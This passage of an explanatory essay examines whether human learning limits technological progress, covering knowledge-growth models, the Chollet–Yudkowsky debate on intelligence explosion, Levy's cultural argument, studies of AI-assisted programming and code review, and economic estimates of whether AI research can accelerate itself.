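The constant *c* depends on the number of researchers and their tools, while κ (kappa) and θ (theta) determine how much is subtracted from new discoveries. If θ is larger than φ, the subtracted amount rises faster than discoveries as knowledge grows, until growth stops. With *c* = 1, κ = 0.1, φ = 0.5 and θ = 2, it stops when *A* reaches 4.64. The ordinary idea production function cannot produce such a ceiling.

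With Tritsaris's baseline values, doubling the number of researchers raises this ceiling by only 20%. Machines that do half of all tasks also raise it by 20%, compared with having no machines. If the number of researchers grew by 1% a year, the ceiling would rise by 0.27% a year, so it would limit the pace of technological change, as the ceiling in Mesoudi's simpler formula does.

The weak point of Tritsaris's model is that it subtracts the cost of checking ideas. Checking takes time, which would reduce how many new ideas people add each year, but it should not destroy ideas they already have. If the cost only reduced the flow of discoveries proportionally, knowledge would keep growing. Tritsaris uses the square of the knowledge stock as an example, without estimating it from data.

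Le Van and colleagues give a better reason for subtracting something, which is that knowledge goes out of date. Suppose researchers add 10 units of knowledge a year and 2% of the stock becomes obsolete each year. The stock levels off at 500, where the 2% lost equals the 10 gained. In this model too, a constant population eventually stops adding to its knowledge. If the population grows, knowledge keeps growing, but more slowly when old ideas make new ones harder to find. In a case without physical capital, where research spending and researchers matter equally, population growth of 1% a year makes ideas grow 2% a year if old knowledge has no direct effect on discovery. If 1% more knowledge directly lowers the flow of ideas by 1%, ideas grow only 0.67% a year.

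When the total effect is strongly negative, knowledge can also rise and fall in cycles. In an extreme case, all knowledge goes out of date each period, and doubling the old stock halves the number of new discoveries. A society that starts with twice its normal stock then alternates forever between half and twice the normal level. Le Van and colleagues say that the values they used to show more complicated cycles are a theoretical stress test, not estimates. The cycles also require much of what people know to become useless before they can replace it, and nothing in the modern record of technology as a whole looks like that.

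## Whether the combined system still waits for its human part

Growth models leave open how easily a machine can take over a researcher's work, and most treat the machine as equipment that people have to improve. But AI systems can write programs, including ones for building better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. If he was right, the speed of human learning would eventually stop affecting the pace of technology. People disagree over whether the history of human culture is evidence against such an explosion.

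### A civilisation that already improves itself

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes books, computers, mathematics and other people. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes much of the essay. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago never learned to read and had few hard problems to practise on. Chollet thinks most of our ability to solve problems lies in civilisation, which has long used its tools to make better tools. He says the result has been roughly linear progress, partly because training takes longer and researchers specialise more narrowly. He therefore expects better brains to make no great difference.

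Chollet had defended the claim of linear progress with a toy model in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 units of effort, and make the remaining discoveries that add up to the most value within that limit. On average, the first three researchers contribute 801, 310 and 246 units of value. Chollet concludes that the value of each newcomer's work falls exponentially, and that science therefore needs exponentially growing resources to advance at a constant speed.

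His figures don't support this. In an exponential fall, each contribution would be smaller than the last by the same proportion, but his fall by 61% and then by 21%. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, which is close to 801 multiplied by the square roots of 1, 2 and 3. Under a square-root rule, four times as many researchers make discoveries worth twice as much in total. If the number of people who have ever worked in the field doubles every 20 years, the value of what they have found doubles every 40. That is still exponential growth, at half the rate, until the field's 100 discoveries start to run out.

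Chollet also modelled an AI that does research on itself. Each discovery makes the AI faster, but is worth less than the one before by a fixed factor. If the discoveries are worth 1, ½, ¼ and so on, their total stays below 2. The AI's speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, so progress falls toward zero. This result follows from assuming that there is only a limited amount to discover. If the discoveries were worth 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total would pass 4 after 31 discoveries and keep growing without limit.

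Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale. CITP, Princeton's centre for information technology policy, notes that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and the efficiency of the programs grew exponentially. Each extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8, so when a rating rises steadily, those odds rise exponentially. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1.

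Windows on Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) agrees with some of Chollet's essay but, like Kurzweil, holds that progress has been speeding up because its results help people make further progress.

### The same brains throughout

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who wrote the reply for MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), objects that the whole historical record comes from one kind of brain. Chollet had argued that if brains were what mattered, people with very high IQs would solve problems that had defeated everyone else and take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. He argues that people differ very little compared with how much minds could differ, so we can learn little from those differences about what a much more powerful mind could do.

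This objection is sound, because the historical record can't show the effect of a factor that has never varied. But for the same reason, a history in which brains stayed the same can't show that faster learners would have sped up technology either.

Yudkowsky therefore compares humans and chimpanzees, two species with different brains. He says anyone who argues that better brains make little difference has to explain why humans can do so much more than chimpanzees.

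The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016) that culture made most of that difference. In 1846 two British ships became stuck in the ice off King William Island in the Arctic. The crews were well equipped and their commander, Sir John Franklin, was on his fourth Arctic expedition, but they all died. A little over 50 years later Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island and survived, because the Netsilik Inuit taught him how. Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Netsilik, but they could not work out in time what the Netsilik had learned over generations.

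Levy also describes an experiment in which adults used a rake to pull sweets towards them with the tines down, so that many slipped through. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and got more sweets, but children copied the adults. Copying even bad methods is a useful habit if methods are usually good and too complicated to reinvent.

Both examples weaken the view that raw intelligence explains human success, but they don't refute Yudkowsky's point, because faithful copying also depends on the brain. If a fairly small change in the brain made cumulative culture possible, then a change in the learner once had enormous effects on the pace of technology, although those effects took a very long time to appear.

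Chollet also claims in his essay that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster, while their computers run at the usual speed and they can do no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. He thinks that giving ordinary researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would speed it up by a factor of five at most.

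The two guesses can't both be right if each step of research has to wait for the one before it. Faster thinking could give a 50-fold gain only if thinking took up at least 98% of the time, and faster computers could then save no more than the other 2%. Both guesses could be right only if researchers reorganised their work, and Yudkowsky assumes that the faster thinkers would choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution have not settled how far they could do this.

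### Copying instead of relearning

Yudkowsky's other argument applies directly to the burden of knowledge. He writes that every time a child is born, people have to start from scratch instead of copying and pasting what they know. Training 1,000 specialists for 20 years each takes 20,000 years of study, and a society must repeat that training in the next generation. A company that has trained one AI model can run 1,000 copies of it without training each one.

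Copying removes the need to train a replacement for a researcher who retires, but a company that wants a more capable model still has to train it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects figures showing that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Yet the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Nothing in human education has improved that fast. AI companies have used the savings to teach their models more, so training has kept getting more expensive even though teaching a model any given body of knowledge now takes far less computing.

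Copies also bring less variety than the same number of different people. Identical programs that start from the same information are likely to try similar ideas, and λ in the idea production function measures this duplication. A developer can vary their instructions or training, but that makes copying more expensive.

Another limit is experience. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post on AI and cultural evolution, argues that data limits every learner, whether a brain or a machine. The engineers who built the Moon rockets succeeded because they were able to keep failing until they had learned enough. The obvious counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything people had discovered about the game over centuries. *Limits to Learning* argues that Go is a special case because a computer can simulate it perfectly,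 so each game AlphaGo Zero played was a quick experiment with a correct result. A program can't learn how a new alloy behaves through self-play, because the rules of a game don't contain that information.

Yudkowsky would accept that a learner needs some experience. He warns against concluding that it needs a lot, since a task that takes people three decades of trial and error might take a better learner three days. Neither side has measured how much experience is necessary, and the answer surely differs between subjects.

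AI research should be one of the easier cases because its experiments run on computers, but those experiments still use a lot of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and the rest went into experiments. That doesn't prove that experiments hold the research back. But a company short of computers would have to wait for results however quickly its programs could propose experiments, and human learning would not be the cause of the delay.

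### Whether machines would want other minds

Levy accepts that machines could acquire a culture of their own and might improve on ours, but he doubts that they would leave people behind. People tend to look for evidence that supports their own theory, which makes them poor judges of it. But a colleague with a rival theory looks for evidence against it, so a scientific community can find errors that none of its members would find alone. This works only if the members disagree. Levy concludes that intelligent machines would have a reason to keep people around as a source of different views, and in good enough condition to do research.

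The argument holds only if people disagree with machines in useful ways, are close enough to the knowledge frontier for their disagreement to matter, and are cheaper than other sources of variety. Levy concedes that machines might be able to simulate diversity, or might develop too fast for people to keep up. Machines might also need only a few people. If a 50th dissenting opinion adds almost nothing to the first 49, the argument gives a reason to consult a few dozen people but little reason to consult more.

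Levy wrote before today's language models and devoted much of the article to AI that had intelligence but no culture. Companies now train AI on vast amounts of human writing, so it starts with much of our written culture but may still lack what nobody has written down. Levy notes that if some know-how can't be put into words, a machine can't get all of human culture from books and newspapers. Apprentices learn this know-how slowly, by working beside someone. As long as it matters, machines will partly depend on people who learned it that way.

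The variety among people may not last either. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to study "cultural collapse", in which people who rely on AI-generated content become more alike, innovate less, and slow cumulative culture down. It distinguishes people who use AI to complement their own work from people who use it as a substitute. These are simulations, not observations, but they point to a tension in Levy's argument, because people may have fewer independent ideas to offer AI as it becomes more useful.

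### Where people hold up AI-assisted programming

Programming is the best place to look for the human part of the system, because many programmers already use AI every day and their work leaves detailed records. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that the company merges into the main version after review.

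*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company came close to its goal in the tenth month. Output hardly changed when the officer announced the goal. It rose by about 12% when a developer first used an AI tool, and kept rising with use until it had doubled after roughly nine months. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain, and the new pull requests were larger than the old ones.

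The nine months look like the time it takes people to learn a new tool, but some of the rise may have come from changes across the whole company and not from each person's practice. AI models improved during those months, and the company's records don't show which model each developer used. When He and colleagues applied strict controls for the calendar month, which remove changes that affected everyone at once, the gain was 1.5-fold instead of twofold.

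Work piled up at code review, where the load on each reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, software was reviewing more changes than people were, and human reviewers were increasingly approving changes without comment. The shortage was of attention rather than skill, because experienced reviewers already knew how to read code but had twice as much of it to read.

The time people spend on review matters more as AI improves. Suppose a change takes five hours to write and one hour to review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the same people can finish three times as many changes, and they spend half their time reviewing. If the writing took no time at all, they could finish at most six times as many, unless they reviewed less carefully or left reviewing to machines.

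The company did both. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging, so there is no sign that quality suffered, though these measures would not catch a poor design that causes trouble years later.

Volunteers who write free software also seem to be choosing to check less. *On Autopilot* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by a person with AI close without any explicit review. About two thirds of them come from people who don't own the code they are changing, and other people approve these contributions faster and with less scrutiny than those of a project's core members. Without AI, the pattern is the opposite. So slow human checking doesn't always limit the pace, because people can stop checking, though they then have less assurance that the work is right.

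The gain in the company also depended on the age of the code. It was largest in projects that began in 2022 or later and almost zero in the oldest ones, whose core dates from 2012. Old programs often depend on unrecorded decisions that engineers learn about only by working on the program for years. If that is why the old projects gained so little, human learning is the limit there, but He and colleagues' comparison can't rule out other reasons, such as AI tools being worse at the older programming languages.

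He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what other companies could expect, because the company they studied was keen on AI and did not limit how much its staff used it. Adoption was not random, and early adopters already produced far more than others, so the researchers compared each developer with their own earlier work.

Faster coding also may not get useful software to people proportionally faster. Testing, or deciding what is worth building, could take up some of the time saved, and users have limited time for new programs, however well programmers learn.

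### Whether AI research can speed itself up

If people hold back ordinary programming, they might also hold back the research that produces better AI. Tom Cunningham and eight other economists and AI researchers examine this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether progress in AI could accelerate by itself, with no growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI models. Their calculation has four steps:

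1. A model that scores one point higher on the index raises the effective amount of research effort by some percentage. Call it *x*.
2. In the data they use, research effort and algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing) both tripled every year. So *x*% more effort eventually gives about *x*% more efficiency.
3. Each 1% of extra efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
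4. One point therefore leads to another 0.065 × *x* points. This equals 1 when *x* is about 15.

Progress accelerates if each point raises research effort by more than 15%, because every gain then leads to a larger one. Below 15%, the gains shrink and die out.

Cunningham and his colleagues estimate *x* from Anthropic's figures. In a survey, the company's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's model of February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below 15%. Cunningham and his colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it is the engineers' own impression.

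At 9%, a gain of one point leads to a further 0.6 points, then 0.3, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points. The feedback more than doubles each improvement without causing runaway progress.

The threshold depends heavily on step 2. Cunningham and his colleagues list several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the table shows what each implies if everything else in the calculation stays the same:

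| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, Anthropic's figure of 9% would be above the threshold. But in a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% a point, below every threshold in the table. The threshold would also be higher if research effort is more than tripling each year, which it may be. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing spent on AI that writes code grew 100-fold in six months. The estimates therefore favour the view that AI research does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but not decisively. Cunningham and his colleagues also expect *x* to rise as models improve.

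An acceleration could start without anyone noticing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for infections. It compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, improvements amplify each other from one development cycle to the next. If each cycle's gain is 1.05 times the previous one, gains take about 14 cycles to double, or seven years at two cycles a year. Rapid progress can also happen with a reproduction number below 1 if companies keep adding people and computers, as they have been doing. The staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, a rate that cannot last long.

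It matters, then, which part of the researchers' work AI cannot yet do. Many people think it is judgement about which ideas are worth trying, often called research taste. Anthropic has compared its models' choices in AI research with those of human researchers, and reports that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. This is again a company's assessment of its own product, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding which project to start. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that judgement will stay with people merely because machines lack it now.

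Cunningham and his colleagues expect AI to help most where results are quick and easy to check. Timing a program shows whether a change has made it faster, whereas testing a new design for an AI model may require an expensive training run. AI could therefore improve quickly at mathematics and programming without the rest of the economy speeding up to match, since tests there take longer and give less clear answers.

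Some of the limits are political and don't depend on how fast people learn. Local opposition limited the pace of AI by ending at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
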